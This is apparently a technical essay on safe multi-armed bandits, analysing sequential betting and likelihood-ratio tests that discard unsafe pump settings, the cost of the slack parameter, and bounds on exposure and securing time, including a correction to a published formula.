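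There is more room for improvement on arms well above the limit. For an arm at 20% damage, the lower bound uses kl(0.20, 0.05), which is 0.140, and comes to 16.5 pulls. The Relaxed Inspector needs 27 pulls because its score compares 5% with 10% rather than with the arm's true rate of 20%. A score that compared 5% with 20% would collect evidence against setting D almost 50% faster. But that score would fall on average for arms with less than about 11% damage, so the learner might never discard an unsafe arm at 10.5%.

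One way around this is a test described by Fischer and Ramdas, which estimates the alternative from the earlier observations and updates it at every step. The false-discard guarantee still holds, since the gambler fixes each bet before seeing the outcome. In their simulations, this test needed more observations than one whose alternative was correct from the start. A learner that doesn't know the damage probabilities can't set the correct alternative, so for the bandit the test should be compared with a score fixed at the limit. Whether an estimate would do better than that score depends on how many of the unsafe arms are far above the limit.

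All of this concerns one arm at a time. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) proves a lower bound for a related problem with several arms. There, the tester only has to establish that at least one arm violates the null hypothesis, so it can concentrate on the arm that yields the most evidence. A safety learner has to find every unsafe arm, so it must still pull the other arms even when it has strong evidence against one.

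### The chance of surviving n pulls

We can't tell much from the average about how long an unlucky run can last. For that we need the Type II error after n pulls, which we can compute exactly from the binomial distribution. The table gives this error for the running example at the last pull on which each of the fourth through eighth damage events would end the test.

| Pulls of the arm | Arm at 10% damage still in use | Arm at 20% damage still in use |
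|---|---|---|
| 12 | 97% | 79% |
| 26 | 88% | 38% |
| 40 | 77% | 15% |
| 54 | 67% | 6% |
| 67 | 59% | 2% |

Half of the arms like setting D are discarded within 23 pulls. For an arm at the limit, the standard deviation of the detection time across runs is about 120 pulls, almost the same as the mean. Many such arms are discarded early, after a cluster of damage events, but a few last several hundred pulls.

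A designer who wants a guarantee for every n can use a simple formula. If the learner still has the arm after n pulls, its likelihood ratio L is below 1/α, so 1/√L is above √α. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability of this by the average of 1/√L divided by √α. The pulls are independent, so the average of 1/√L is the n-th power of its average for a single pull. For an arm at the limit, that single-pull average is

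ρ = √(μ(μ − ε)) + √((1 − μ)(1 − μ + ε)).

The probability of surviving n pulls is therefore at most ρⁿ/√α. This probability is even smaller for arms above the limit, because they have more damage events, which lower 1/√L. The Bhattacharyya coefficient ρ measures how much two distributions overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and smaller the more they differ.

In the running example ρ is 0.99537, so each pull lowers the bound by just under half a percent. For the first 248 pulls the bound is above 1 and gives no information. It reaches 5% after 895 pulls and 1% after 1,242. Cutting α from 0.1 to 0.01 would add 248 pulls to each of these counts.

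The formula overstates the time needed to discard an unsafe arm. It uses only the score after n pulls, so it leaves out cases where the score crossed the threshold earlier and fell back. It also gives too much weight to scores far below the threshold. A diffusion approximation, which treats the score as a continuous random motion with the same drift and variance, suggests that the miss rate at the limit falls to 5% after roughly 350 pulls. For an arm at 20% damage, the formula's corresponding calculation guarantees a miss rate of 5% after 112 pulls, while the exact number is 59.

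The formula is most useful for showing that the Type II error shrinks at least exponentially with the number of pulls, so each further reduction by a given factor takes the same number of pulls. The error stays above zero after any finite number of pulls, because an unsafe arm with a damage probability below 1 can be pulled any number of times without causing damage.

### Fixed-size and two-sided tests

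Suppose the controller instead ran every setting a fixed number of times and then decided once. To discard a protected arm at 5% damage with probability at most 10%, and to keep an arm at 10% damage with probability at most 5%, the usual normal approximation gives

n = ((1.282 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90))/0.05)² ≈ 239 pulls.

The numbers 1.282 and 1.645 are the points that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 10% and 5%.

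For an arm at the limit, the Relaxed Inspector needs about half as many pulls on average as the fixed test. The difference is much larger for setting D, where the Relaxed Inspector needs 27 pulls and the fixed test needs 239, because the fixed test continues even when an arm has tripped in a fifth of its first hundred runs.

The fixed test does better if the plant must decide after exactly 239 pulls. It misses 5% of arms at the limit, while the running test would still have roughly 12% of them. A test that can stop at any time uses part of its tolerance on early discards, so its slowest runs take longer. The running test's lower average matters more to a designer who counts exposure, but the fixed test can be the better choice when there is a hard deadline and unsafe arms are close to the limit.

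Wald's two-sided test can also clear an arm. With α = 0.1 and a 1% chance β of clearing an unsafe arm, its usual thresholds are 2.293 for a discard and −4.500 for clearance. Ignoring overshoot, it ends after about 108 pulls for an arm at the limit and about 229 for one at 5% damage. The one-sided test takes 111 pulls at the limit by the same calculation, so the two-sided test saves fewer than four pulls per unsafe arm.

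In return, about one in a hundred unsafe arms at the limit stays in use permanently, and its exposure keeps growing. The saving is gone after about 380 more pulls of a cleared arm, since 1% of 380 is 3.8. A controller that makes thousands of runs passes that point quickly.

No other test with the same or smaller error probabilities has a lower average sample size at either of the two tested rates. Fischer and Ramdas recount this result of Wald and Wolfowitz, but warn that it doesn't apply directly to the usual thresholds, which are approximations that ignore overshoot. With those thresholds, the real error probabilities may exceed the intended ones, although their sum cannot exceed α + β. In the pump example, the probability of a false discard is at most 10.1% instead of 10%, and the probability of wrongly clearing an arm is at most 1.11% instead of 1%. Thresholds of log(1/α) and log β keep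 both errors within their intended limits but make the tests somewhat longer.

The two-sided test is more attractive if observing damage is expensive. For instance, if detecting a trip required a temporary sensor, the plant could remove the sensor from a setting once the test cleared it. For a setting that trips in 5% of runs, that would take about 229 runs on average.

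## The slack and the arms in between

The detection times in the previous section all assume a slack of 0.05. The slack caps how long an unsafe arm can last and determines what happens to the in-between arms, which are within the limit but unprotected.

### Why a time bound needs a slack

With a slack of zero, the two tested rates are equal. A damage event then adds log(μ/μ) = 0 to the score and a clean pull subtracts nothing, so the score stays at zero and the learner never discards an arm.

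A different test would not remove the problem. Suppose a test discards an arm at exactly 10% damage with probability at most α, and every arm above 10% with probability one. The nearest protected arm is now at 10% instead of 5%, so by the lower bound from the previous section, an arm with damage probability p lasts at least

log(1/α)/kl(p, μ)

pulls on average. The divergence shrinks to zero as p falls towards μ. With α = 0.1, the minimum is 52 pulls for an arm at 20% damage, 4,265 for one at 11% and about 416,000 for one at 10.1%. No single number of pulls covers every unsafe arm. A designer who wants such a number has to leave a gap between the arms that the test protects and the arms that it must find in time.

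Castellano and colleagues put the gap below the limit, so the time bound covers every unsafe arm but the arms in between lose their protection. The gap could instead go above the limit. A test comparing 10% with 15% would protect every arm within the limit, and the learner would discard an arm at 15% after 188 to 221 pulls on average. But the score would fall on average for any arm below 12.4% damage, so the learner might keep an unsafe arm at 11% forever. The better choice depends on whether the designer would rather lose acceptable arms or keep slightly unacceptable ones.

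### What a smaller slack costs

A Taylor expansion around ε = 0 gives, for a small slack,

kl(μ, μ − ε) ≈ ε²/(2μ(1 − μ)).

The detection time at the limit is roughly log(1/α) divided by this divergence, so it grows with the inverse square of the slack but only with the logarithm of 1/α. The square comes from random variation in the damage count. After n pulls, two arms whose rates differ by ε differ by nε damage events on average, while each count varies randomly by about √(nμ(1 − μ)). The difference can be reliably distinguished from this variation only when n is large compared with μ(1 − μ)/ε².

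In the running example, the approximation gives 0.0139 and the exact divergence is 0.0207. The approximation is closer at smaller slacks, and is about 6% too low at ε = 0.01. As the slack shrinks, the exact divergence at first falls faster than the square of the slack, so halving the slack from 0.05 to 0.025 divides the divergence by five instead of four. The table shows the calculated consequences for a limit of 0.10 and a tolerance of 0.1.

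| Slack | Protected up to | Discarded for certain from | Average detection time at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 35 to 55 pulls |
| 0.05 | 5% | 7.2% | 111 to 145 |
| 0.025 | 7.5% | 8.7% | 560 to 630 |
| 0.0125 | 8.75% | 9.4% | 2,452 to 2,594 |

The extra pulls needed to halve the slack could instead make the tolerance much stricter. If the slack stays at 0.05, raising the number of pulls from 111 to 560 lets a designer lower α from 0.1 to about 0.00001.

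Reducing the slack delays detection less for arms well above the limit. For setting D, which trips in 20% of runs, halving the slack raises the average detection time from 24–31 pulls to 65–73. The average gain per pull for such an arm is roughly proportional to the slack, not to its square, so at small slacks each further halving about doubles the detection time.

### What happens to the in-between arms

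The guarantees cover neither the survival nor the removal of arms with damage probabilities between μ − ε and μ. Castellano and colleagues call the test "inconclusive" for these arms, which is true of the guarantees, but the test itself still reaches a decision on many of them.

If λ₀ is again what a damage event adds to the score and λ₁ what a clean pull subtracts, the score of an arm with damage probability p rises on average whenever

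p > λ₁/(λ₀ + λ₁).

This break-even rate, 7.24% in the running example, is also the slope of the line from the discard rule. With probability one, the learner eventually discards any arm above that rate, including those between 7.24% and 10%, which meet the limit. At exactly 7.24%, the score has no trend, but its random fluctuations still take it across the threshold with probability one, after an infinite average time.

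Setting C trips in 8% of runs, so it is one of these arms. It gains 0.0057 per pull on average and lasts between 403 and 525 pulls. A stricter tolerance only delays the loss, because α changes the threshold but not the average gain. With α = 0.001, C lasts between 1,210 and 1,331 pulls on average, but the learner still eventually discards it.

Below the break-even rate, an arm has a chance of surviving forever, and the gambler from the proof of the guarantee helps to calculate it. For an arm at 6%, the gambler's money grows by an average factor of 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.947 = 1.011 per pull. The game now favours the gambler, so the bound α no longer applies. But we can raise the money to a power h. For h below 1, this reduces the effect of the doublings more than that of the small losses, and for one value of h the game is fair again:

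p × e^(hλ₀) + (1 − p) × e^(−hλ₁) = 1.

For an arm at 6%, h is 0.522. The same argument applies with the money raised to the power h and a threshold of (1/α)^h, so the probability that the learner ever discards the arm is at most α^h. This bound is a one-sided form of Wald's operating characteristic, which gives a test's probability of keeping the null hypothesis at each possible true rate.

| Damage probability of the arm | h | Highest possible chance of ever losing it (α = 0.1) |
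|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.10 | 0.08% |
| 3% | 2.22 | 0.6% |
| 4% | 1.55 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 1 | 10% |
| 6% | 0.52 | 30% |
| 7% | 0.095 | 80% |
| 7.24% to 10% | none | 100% (certain) |

The actual probabilities are somewhat lower because of the overshoot. The gambler holds between 10 and 20 units at a discard, so the chance of losing an arm is at least (α/2)^h, or 21% at 6% damage.

In the table, only a protected arm with a damage probability right at 5% comes near the 10% chance of being discarded that the guarantee allows. If the damage probabilities of the protected arms are spread evenly between 0 and 5%, the learner loses at most about 1.5% of these arms on average.

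Suppose that all arms are spread evenly between 0 and 20% damage, as in the 2020 simulation, so that half of them are within the designer's limit. The learner is certain to discard about 28% of these, namely those between 7.24% and 10%. Integrating α^h over the lower rates adds at most another 10%, nearly all of it from arms between 5% and 7.24%. The learner may therefore discard more than a third of the arms within the limit, even though its guarantee for the protected arms still holds.

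The conservation ratio leaves out this loss because it counts only protected arms. A designer who looks at that ratio alone will conclude that the method discards far fewer safe arms than it does. In the long run, a learner with limit 0.10 and slack 0.05 behaves as if the limit were about 0.07. How much this matters depends on what the lost arms were worth. If the pump moves more water at settings that trip more often, the settings with trip rates between 0.07 and 0.10 may be the best ones the plant was willing to use.

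A smaller slack narrows this band. For small ε, the break-even rate is close to μ − ε/2, so the learner is certain to lose roughly the upper half of the in-between arms, however small the slack is. Halving the slack to 0.025 shrinks the band of certain loss from 2.8 to 1.3 percentage points but makes detection take five times as long. Castellano and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, noting that with a larger slack the learner finds unsafe arms faster but more arms are left without a guarantee.

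### Tests that adapt to the distance from the limit

Statisticians have long studied tests that need no slack. These tests protect every arm at or below the limit with probability 1 − α and discard every unsafe arm with probability one. Their detection time depends on how far an arm is above the limit, and no single time bound holds for all unsafe arms.

The gambler can build such a test by dividing the starting unit equally among four accounts, which bet on damage rates of 11%, 15%, 20% and 30%, each against 10%. Each account holds a quarter of the likelihood ratio of its rate against 10%, so the total is a *mixture of likelihood ratios*. If the arm's damage rate is at or below 10%, no account grows on average, and neither does the total. The learner can therefore discard the arm when the total reaches 1/α, with the usual guarantee.

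An unsafe arm makes the best-matched account grow quickly. For setting D that is the 20% account, which has to grow 40-fold to reach 10 units by itself. By the overshoot argument from the previous section, this takes at most 99 pulls on average, against a minimum of 52 for any test without slack. Needing 40-fold growth instead of 10-fold adds only log 4 to the required score. But the lowest of the four accounts, at 11%, breaks even at about 10.5%, so the learner may keep an unsafe arm at 10.3% forever. To catch every unsafe arm, the gambler needs accounts at rates arbitrarily close to the limit.

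A continuous mixture provides them. Agrawal and colleagues work out an example for normally distributed observations with variance 1, where the null is a mean of zero. They spread the gambler's money over all possible means according to a standard normal curve, and the total after n observations with sum S is

exp(S²/(2(n + 1)))/√(n + 1).

The square root appears in the denominator because the mean is unknown. It lowers the score by ½ log(n + 1), or about 3.5 after 1,000 observations. As α shrinks, this reduction becomes small relative to log(1/α), and the average detection time approaches the minimum for every positive mean.

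The table compares the Relaxed Inspector with the theoretical minimum for tests without slack, both at α = 0.1.

| Damage probability | Relaxed Inspector, slack 0.05 | Minimum for any test without slack |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | discarded after 403 to 525 pulls | kept with probability at least 90% |
| 10.5% | 94 to 123 pulls | 16,822 pulls |
| 11% | 82 to 107 | 4,265 |
| 15% | 40 to 52 | 188 |
| 20% | 24 to 31 | 52 |
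| 30% | 14 to 18 | 15 |

Protecting setting C at least doubles the average detection time for arms at 15% and 20% damage, and multiplies it many times for arms near the limit. At 30% damage it adds almost no time in principle, although a real test would take longer than the minimum.

Exposure overstates the harm caused by slow detection near the limit. An arm at 11% that lasts 4,265 pulls causes about 43 more damage events than an arm exactly at the limit would. In setting D, the excess is about 5 events over 52 pulls. The excess damage grows with the inverse of the distance from the limit, while the number of pulls grows with the inverse square. The excess damage still has no upper bound as the arm approaches the limit, so a designer who must promise a maximum amount of harm needs a slack.

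### The iterated logarithm near the limit

The minimum in the table is too optimistic for arms extremely close to the limit. With a slack, the line that the damage count has to cross rises more slowly than μ per pull. Without one, an arm at exactly 10% has to stay below the boundary with probability 1 − α, although its count rises by an average of 0.10 per pull. By the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes the largest swings of a random sum, the count's fluctuations around 0.10n repeatedly reach about √(2μ(1 − μ)n log log n). So the boundary has to curve above 0.10n by at least about that much. *Power-One Tests Based on Sample Sums* (Lai, 1977) studies tests that stop when a running sum crosses a moving boundary, and how their average sample size behaves near the edge of the null hypothesis.

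An arm at μ + δ leads the 10% arm by δn events on average, and is detected when this lead exceeds the curve. Solving for n gives a detection time proportional to log log(1/δ)/δ², slightly more than the 1/δ² of the simple minimum. Farrell (1964) proved this in *Asymptotic Behavior of Expected Sample Size in Certain One Sided Tests* for a broad class of one-parameter distributions, which includes yes/no outcomes, and showed that some tests attain this rate.

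Agrawal and colleagues extend the lower bound to much more general data, and their proof gives another explanation for the extra factor. Take a series of unsafe arms, each closer to the limit than the last by a constant factor. A fast test would have to discard the i-th arm within a certain window of pull counts. During that window, an arm exactly at the limit has some chance of producing a similar record and being falsely discarded. If the unsafe arms are spaced far enough apart, the windows don't overlap, so these chances add up, and their sum must stay below α. If the detection time grew only as 1/δ², the chance would be about the same in every window, and the sum would exceed any α. With the extra factor log log(1/δ), the i-th chance is about i^(−2c), where c is a constant multiplying the detection time. If c is too small, the sum is still too large.

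A test can therefore beat the iterated-logarithm rate at a few selected distances, but it cannot do so at most distances. The argument holds only if the unsafe arms all approach the same protected arm. Agrawal and colleagues give a counterexample in which the first observation reveals which alternative applies, and the extra factor disappears.

The factor also disappears when the alternative is known in advance. Robbins and Siegmund showed this for normal observations with variance 1 in *The Expected Sample Size of Some Tests of Power One* (1974), as Agrawal and colleagues recount. To tell a known mean m from zero, their test needs about 2 log(1/α)/m² observations, however small m is. If the test has to cover every positive mean, the number rises to the order of log log(1/m)/m² as m shrinks. With a slack, the two rates that the Relaxed Inspector tests are fixed, so its alternative is known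 in advance.

In practice, the iterated logarithm hardly matters for the pump, because at any realistic distance from the limit the 1/δ² factor causes nearly all of the delay. With α = 0.1, Farrell's expression exceeds the simple minimum only when an arm is less than about 0.0000025 above the limit, and finding such an arm would take around 70 billion pulls. This comparison is rough because Farrell's result is asymptotic. Pollak and Siegmund (1975), in *Approximations to the Expected Sample Size of Certain Sequential Tests*, report that their large-sample formulas for mixture tests agreed with simulations at the sample sizes one would expect in applications.

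### Betting scores for damage between 0 and 1

So far, damage has been a yes/no outcome. Suppose the plant instead records the fraction of each run lost to a trip, a number between 0 and 1, and wants the average loss to be at most 10%. Infinitely many distributions have the same average, so the learner has no single likelihood ratio to use, but it can still bet.

The general tool is an *e-process* for a null hypothesis, a running score that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null whenever one stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the data so far. The gambler's money is one example. A learner that discards an arm once its e-process reaches 1/α keeps the usual guarantee. Every nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 is an e-process, and these are enough for averages of bounded damage. Agrawal and colleagues note that for some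 other null hypotheses every such supermartingale can never increase, so a useful test needs the wider definition.

For damage Xᵢ between 0 and 1 at the i-th pull of an arm, a betting score is

Eₙ = (1 + s₁(X₁ − μ)) × (1 + s₂(X₂ − μ)) × … × (1 + sₙ(Xₙ − μ)).

The gambler chooses each stake sᵢ between 0 and 1/μ before seeing Xᵢ. If the arm's average damage is at most μ, each factor averages at most 1, whatever the distribution. The upper limit of 1/μ keeps the gambler's money from becoming negative after a clean pull.

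With a stake of 1.11 and a limit of 0.10, a run lost completely doubles the money, a run that loses 40% multiplies it by 1.33, and a clean run multiplies it by 0.89. When damage is yes/no, the factors for a complete loss and a clean run are the likelihood ratios of a 20% damage rate against 10%. More generally, the stake (q − μ)/(μ(1 − μ)) gives the likelihood ratio of a rate q against μ. The Relaxed Inspector is also a betting score, with 0.05 in place of μ and a constant stake of 1.053.

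*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops this approach, which also yields *time-uniform confidence bounds*. The learner runs a separate betting score for every candidate limit m and rules out each m whose score has reached 1/α. With probability at least 1 − α, the arm's true average is never below the smallest remaining m, however often the learner checks. Discarding an arm when this lower bound passes 0.10 is equivalent to the test with μ = 0.10, but the designer also learns how dangerous the arm is and can change the limit later without new data.

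The methods differ mainly in how they choose the stakes. According to *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022), Orabona and Jun used Cover's "universal portfolio", an investment method that averages over all constant stakes. This is again a mixture, but over stakes instead of damage rates. The gambler can also set each stake from a running estimate of the arm's average, as in the test that Fischer and Ramdas describe.

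The choice of e-process matters because one that grows at the best possible long-run rate can still have an infinite average detection time. Agrawal and colleagues construct an example that waits for a random number of observations before it starts betting. The wait is always finite, so the test eventually rejects every false null, but the mean wait is infinite. A guarantee of discarding every unsafe arm with probability one is therefore weaker than a guarantee of finite average exposure to unsafe arms.

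### What the good-arm study proves and measures

Cho, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Maximization for Pure Exploration*, combine a betting score with a rule for choosing which arm to pull. They look for "good" arms, whose average reward is above a threshold. If reward is replaced by damage, a good arm is an unsafe one, and their sampling rule, which favours the arms that look most rewarding, would pull the arms that look most harmful first. They also run a second betting score on each arm to certify that its average is below the threshold, and they stop pulling the arm once it is certified.

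Their stake is (m̂ − μ)/(μ(1 − μ)), where m̂ is the arm's average so far. It is never negative in the test for unsafe arms, and it stays slightly below 1/μ so that the gambler cannot lose everything on a single clean pull.

Under this rule, having to learn the stake reduces the gambler's winnings over setting D's first 16 pulls. The damage event at pull 2 raises the estimate to 50%, so the gambler bets too much and loses on the next four clean pulls. After pull 16, when the Relaxed Inspector discarded D, the gambler has only 1.9 units. A gambler who knew from the start that D trips in 20% of runs, and bet accordingly against 10%, would have 8.8 units, still short of 10.

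Cho and colleagues prove that the rule is close to the best possible in the worst case. They show that, for an arm with a given average, the logarithm of the best score can grow at a rate of kl(p, μ) per pull under the least favourable distribution. That distribution is yes/no damage, where every outcome is at one of the two extremes. Partial damage with the same average allows faster growth because the logarithm of each factor is a concave function of the damage.

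Their score approaches this rate, up to a term of order √(log n/n). That term shrinks slowly and is still 0.083 at n = 1,000, nearly twice the growth rate of 0.044 for setting D. The theorem therefore guarantees little over the first thousand pulls unless the unspecified constant in front of the term is small.

Another theorem covers the average number of pulls needed to label every arm. As the permitted error δ tends to zero, this number divided by log(1/δ) approaches the sum of 1/kl(p, μ) over the arms, and no method can do better in the worst case. The proof covers a modified algorithm that discards all its evidence whenever it labels an arm as good. Cho and colleagues made this change to simplify the analysis. They expect the modified algorithm to perform far worse in practice and left it out of their experiments. The theorem also requires all the arms to have different averages, but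 in their simulations with 10 and 20 arms, many arms have the same average.

In these simulations, the threshold is 0.5 and the permitted error is 0.05. The two good arms average 0.60 and 0.55, and the others average 0.45 or 0.40. Each setting has 200 runs. Cho and colleagues compare their method with three earlier ones, which use a simpler confidence bound, and with an oracle that is given the averages. HDoC, from Kano and colleagues (2019), is the strongest of the earlier methods in most comparisons.

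| Average pulls until every arm has a label | Betting score | HDoC | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 arms, yes/no rewards | 3,589 | 10,729 | 2,506 |
| 4 arms, mixed rewards | 2,366 | 10,857 | 1,963 |
| 20 arms, yes/no rewards | 22,417 | 57,720 | 16,870 |
| 20 arms, mixed rewards | 15,124 | 58,446 | 12,755 |

Across all settings and stopping points, the betting method needed 56% to 78% fewer pulls than the best earlier method. In the "mixed" setting, half the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they vary less around the same average. The betting method adapts to the lower variation and finishes about a third sooner. HDoC does not finish sooner, because its confidence bound always allows for the greatest possible variation.

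This weakness would be severe at a damage limit of 10%, where outcomes vary much less than at 50%. With a single arm and α = 0.1, HDoC's bound would take about 860 pulls to discard a setting that trips in exactly 20% of its runs, compared with the minimum of 52.

Cho and colleagues also paired each method's test with the other's sampling rule. With four arms and yes/no rewards, their test needed 3,606 pulls under HDoC's sampling rule, almost the same as under their own. HDoC's test needed 10,707 pulls under their sampling rule. Nearly all the time saved in labeling every arm therefore comes from the test. The sampling rule matters more for finding the first good arm, especially when there are many arms.

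For four arms, the asymptotic formula predicts 1,494 pulls. Cho and colleagues use a threshold of 2K/δ instead of 1/δ because they run two tests on each of K arms, and this raises the prediction to 2,531, close to the oracle's 2,506. We estimate that the method needs about a thousand more pulls than the oracle, or about 40% more, to find the right stakes.

A simulated dose-finding trial gave similar results. It used response rates from a study of secukinumab, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, in which only the highest dose had a response rate above 50%, at 53.7%. The betting method identified that dose after 3,445 simulated patients on average, compared with 9,798 for HDoC. Even 3,445 is far more than most trials can enrol. The number is so high because the dose's response rate is less than four percentage points above the threshold.

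No method mislabelled an arm in the main comparison. Two of the 4,800 runs in the swapping experiment contained a mislabelled arm, and Cho and colleagues left these out of the average times. The permitted chance of an error was 5% per run, so the tests were much more cautious than they had to be. Part of that caution comes from the threshold of 2K/δ, which is set as if the error probabilities of all the tests added up.

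## From one arm to the whole set

The learner runs a separate test on each arm but can pull only one arm per round. The tests set its total exposure, and the rule for choosing arms determines when that exposure happens and how long it takes to find the last unsafe arm.

### Exposure under any sampling rule

Each arm's outcomes can be treated as if they were written on a stack of cards before the first round. Pulling an arm turns over the next card in its stack. The learner discards the arm at the card where its score first reaches the threshold, and the position of that card depends only on the stack. The sampling rule can change the order in which the learner draws from the stacks, but the learner can't draw past that card in any stack.

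The number of pulls of an unsafe arm therefore never exceeds its detection time, whatever the rule. Adding up the averages for the M unsafe arms gives

average exposure ≤ M × (bound on one arm's average detection time).

With the corrected detection time of 145 pulls, the average exposure in the running example is at most 145 for one unsafe arm and at most 72,500 for 500. The number of safe arms does not affect these bounds. The same argument applies to protected arms. The learner discards one only if the score crosses the threshold somewhere in that arm's stack, which happens with probability at most α under any rule.

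All rules that eventually find every unsafe arm end with the same average exposure, because they all see the same outcomes from those arms before discarding them. A rule that rarely pulls an unsafe arm can take a long time to find it. For example, a reward learner might pull an unrewarding arm about 10 log t times in the first t rounds. If that arm is at the 10% limit, it is discarded after 123 pulls on average, and the learner won't reach the 123rd pull until about round 220,000.

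### A minimum share of pulls for every arm

To bound the securing time, we have to rule out such neglect. Castellano and colleagues call a sampling rule *λ-soft* if, in every round, it pulls each remaining arm with probability at least

λ/(number of arms remaining),

where λ is between 0 and 1. Uniform random sampling has λ = 1. A learner that samples uniformly with probability 0.1, and otherwise lets a reward algorithm choose, has λ = 0.1. With 1,000 arms left, it pulls each of them with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 per round.

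In 2020, Castellano and colleagues considered only uniform sampling and gave no bound on the securing time. The journal version gives bounds for all λ-soft rules. It formally defines these rules as having probabilities that depend only on which arms remain, which excludes reward algorithms that react to outcomes. But the proofs rely only on the minimum share, so the bounds also apply to such algorithms.

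### Securing time when no damage is acceptable

Suppose the limit is zero and j unsafe arms remain. All K − M safe arms are also still there, because the first-damage rule never discards a safe arm. The next pull goes to an unsafe arm with probability at least λj/(K − M + j). It then causes damage with probability at least μ_low, a lower bound on the damage probabilities of the unsafe arms. The average wait for the next discard is therefore at most (K − M + j)/(λ μ_low j). Adding up the waits from j = M down to j = 1 gives

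average securing time ≤ (M + (K − M)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M))/(λ μ_low).

Castellano and colleagues then replace the sum of fractions by log(M + 1), and state the bound as

(M + (K − M) log(M + 1))/(λ μ_low).

This last step is wrong because the sum is always larger than log(M + 1). With two arms, one that always causes damage and one that never does, uniform sampling needs 2 rounds on average to find the bad arm, but the published formula gives 1.69. Replacing log(M + 1) with 1 + log M repairs the bound.

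The published formula's error is small in larger sets. With 1,000 arms, of which 500 cause damage in 10% of pulls and the others never do, uniform sampling takes 38,964 rounds on average to discard all the unsafe arms, and the formula gives 36,083. The first discard comes after 20 rounds on average. When only one unsafe arm is left among the 500 safe ones, discarding it takes another 5,010 rounds on average.

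The journal version also gives a deadline that the learner misses with probability at most δ. This deadline is 1 + log(1/δ) times the bound on the average. For δ = 0.05 it is about four times that bound, or 156,000 rounds in the example after correcting the sum. A direct approximation gives about 51,000 rounds, so the deadline is valid but roughly three times longer than necessary.

### Securing time when some damage is acceptable

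With a limit above zero, Castellano and colleagues derive the securing time from the exposure. As long as an unsafe arm remains, there are at most K − M other arms, so the next pull goes to an unsafe arm with probability at least λ/(K − M + 1). Each round therefore adds at least that much to the exposure on average. Total exposure averages at most M times the detection time, which limits the number of rounds:

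average securing time ≤ M(K − M + 1)/λ × (bound on one arm's average detection time).

For 1,000 arms with 500 unsafe and uniform sampling, M(K − M + 1) is 250,500. The bound is about 28 million rounds with the published detection time of 112.5 pulls, and about 36 million with the corrected 145. A designer who doesn't know M would have to plan for this case, since M(K − M + 1) is largest when about half the arms are unsafe.

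The bound is very loose here because the proof treats every round as if only one unsafe arm were left among the 500 safe ones, although half of the pulls go to unsafe arms at the start. If 500 arms are barely above the limit and the other 500 are at 5% damage, a diffusion approximation suggests that sampling the arms evenly takes roughly half a million rounds.

Round-robin sampling, in which the learner pulls each remaining arm once per sweep, gives a much better bound. An unsafe arm survives n pulls with probability at most ρⁿ/√α, where ρ is 0.99537 in the running example, so the probability that at least one of M unsafe arms survives n sweeps is at most Mρⁿ/√α. Summing these bounds over n, with any above 1 replaced by 1, shows that the learner discards the last of 500 unsafe arms after at most 1,805 sweeps on average. The other 500 arms get at most one pull each per sweep, and the unsafe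 arms get at most 145 pulls each on average. The total is therefore at most about 975,000 rounds on average.

The table gives these bounds for 1,000 arms and α = 0.1, using the corrected detection time.

| Unsafe arms | Average exposure at most | Average securing time at most, uniform sampling | Average securing time at most, round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| 10 | 1,450 | 1.4 million | 0.95 million |
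| 100 | 14,500 | 13 million | 1.3 million |
| 500 | 72,500 | 36 million | 0.98 million |
| 900 | 130,500 | 13 million | 0.32 million |

The large gap between the last two columns comes mainly from the proofs, because uniform sampling also spreads pulls almost evenly over a long run. With a single unsafe arm, the general bound is close to the true value. If that arm is barely above the limit and the other 999 never cause damage, uniform sampling takes about 123,000 rounds on average, so the published formula's 112,500 is too low.

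### A certificate that the set is secure

The learner can't observe the securing time, because it doesn't know M and never declares an arm safe. A bound on the average securing time doesn't help much. By Markov's inequality, the learner would have to wait 20 times the general bound, about 727 million rounds, to be 95% sure that it had found all the unsafe arms.

The survival bound gives a much shorter wait. At most K arms are unsafe, so the probability that any unsafe arm survives n pulls is at most Kρⁿ/√α. For 1,000 arms and α = 0.1, this bound falls to 5% at n = 2,384, so once every remaining arm has been pulled that many times, there is at most a 5% chance that an unsafe arm remains in the set. Round-robin sampling reaches that point within about 2.4 million rounds, whatever M is.

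The five pump settings need 1,242 pulls each. A set of 1,000 arms needs only about twice as many pulls per arm, because each tenfold increase in the number of arms adds 496. The requirement for 1,000 arms is probably higher than necessary, since the diffusion approximation gives around 1,600 pulls per arm.

The 5% applies to the whole procedure, and the designer has to choose the number of pulls before seeing the results. It isn't the probability that a particular remaining arm is unsafe. The certificate also doesn't show that the remaining arms are protected, and an arm at 6% damage may well be among them.

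The designer can clear most arms sooner by using their scores. For an unsafe arm, the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio is a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that its score ever falls to −x is at most e^(−x). The lower threshold in Wald's two-sided test rests on the same reasoning. The designer can split the 5% equally between the scores and the pull counts. An arm is then cleared when its score falls to −10.6 or when it has had 2,533 pulls, whichever comes first.

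The learner needs 196 pulls to clear an arm that never causes damage, and about 634 on average for one with a 5% damage rate. Arms at 7% often need the full 2,533 pulls because their scores fall slowly. Unlike in Wald's test, the learner can keep testing an arm after clearing it, so it can still discard an unsafe arm that it cleared by mistake.

### The published simulations

In their 2020 simulation, Castellano and colleagues sampled uniformly from 1,000 arms with damage probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and averaged 16 runs. They set the slack to 0.05 and plotted exposure and the safety ratio over time for several values of α. Both curves eventually flattened, which they took to mean that the learner had found every unsafe arm and was no longer discarding safe ones.

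They then varied the slack as well and plotted the final values. The journal version repeats this experiment with standard errors and uses the corrected conservation ratio. In both papers, raising α or ε lowers the final exposure but also the share of protected arms that the learner keeps.

The charts show exposure divided by the total number of arms, 1,000. About half the arms are unsafe, so the plotted value is about half of an unsafe arm's average detection time. The table gives calculated values for this mix of arms.

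| Slack | Tolerance α | Average detection time | Exposure per arm in the set | Protected arms lost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 52 pulls | 26 | 1.5% |
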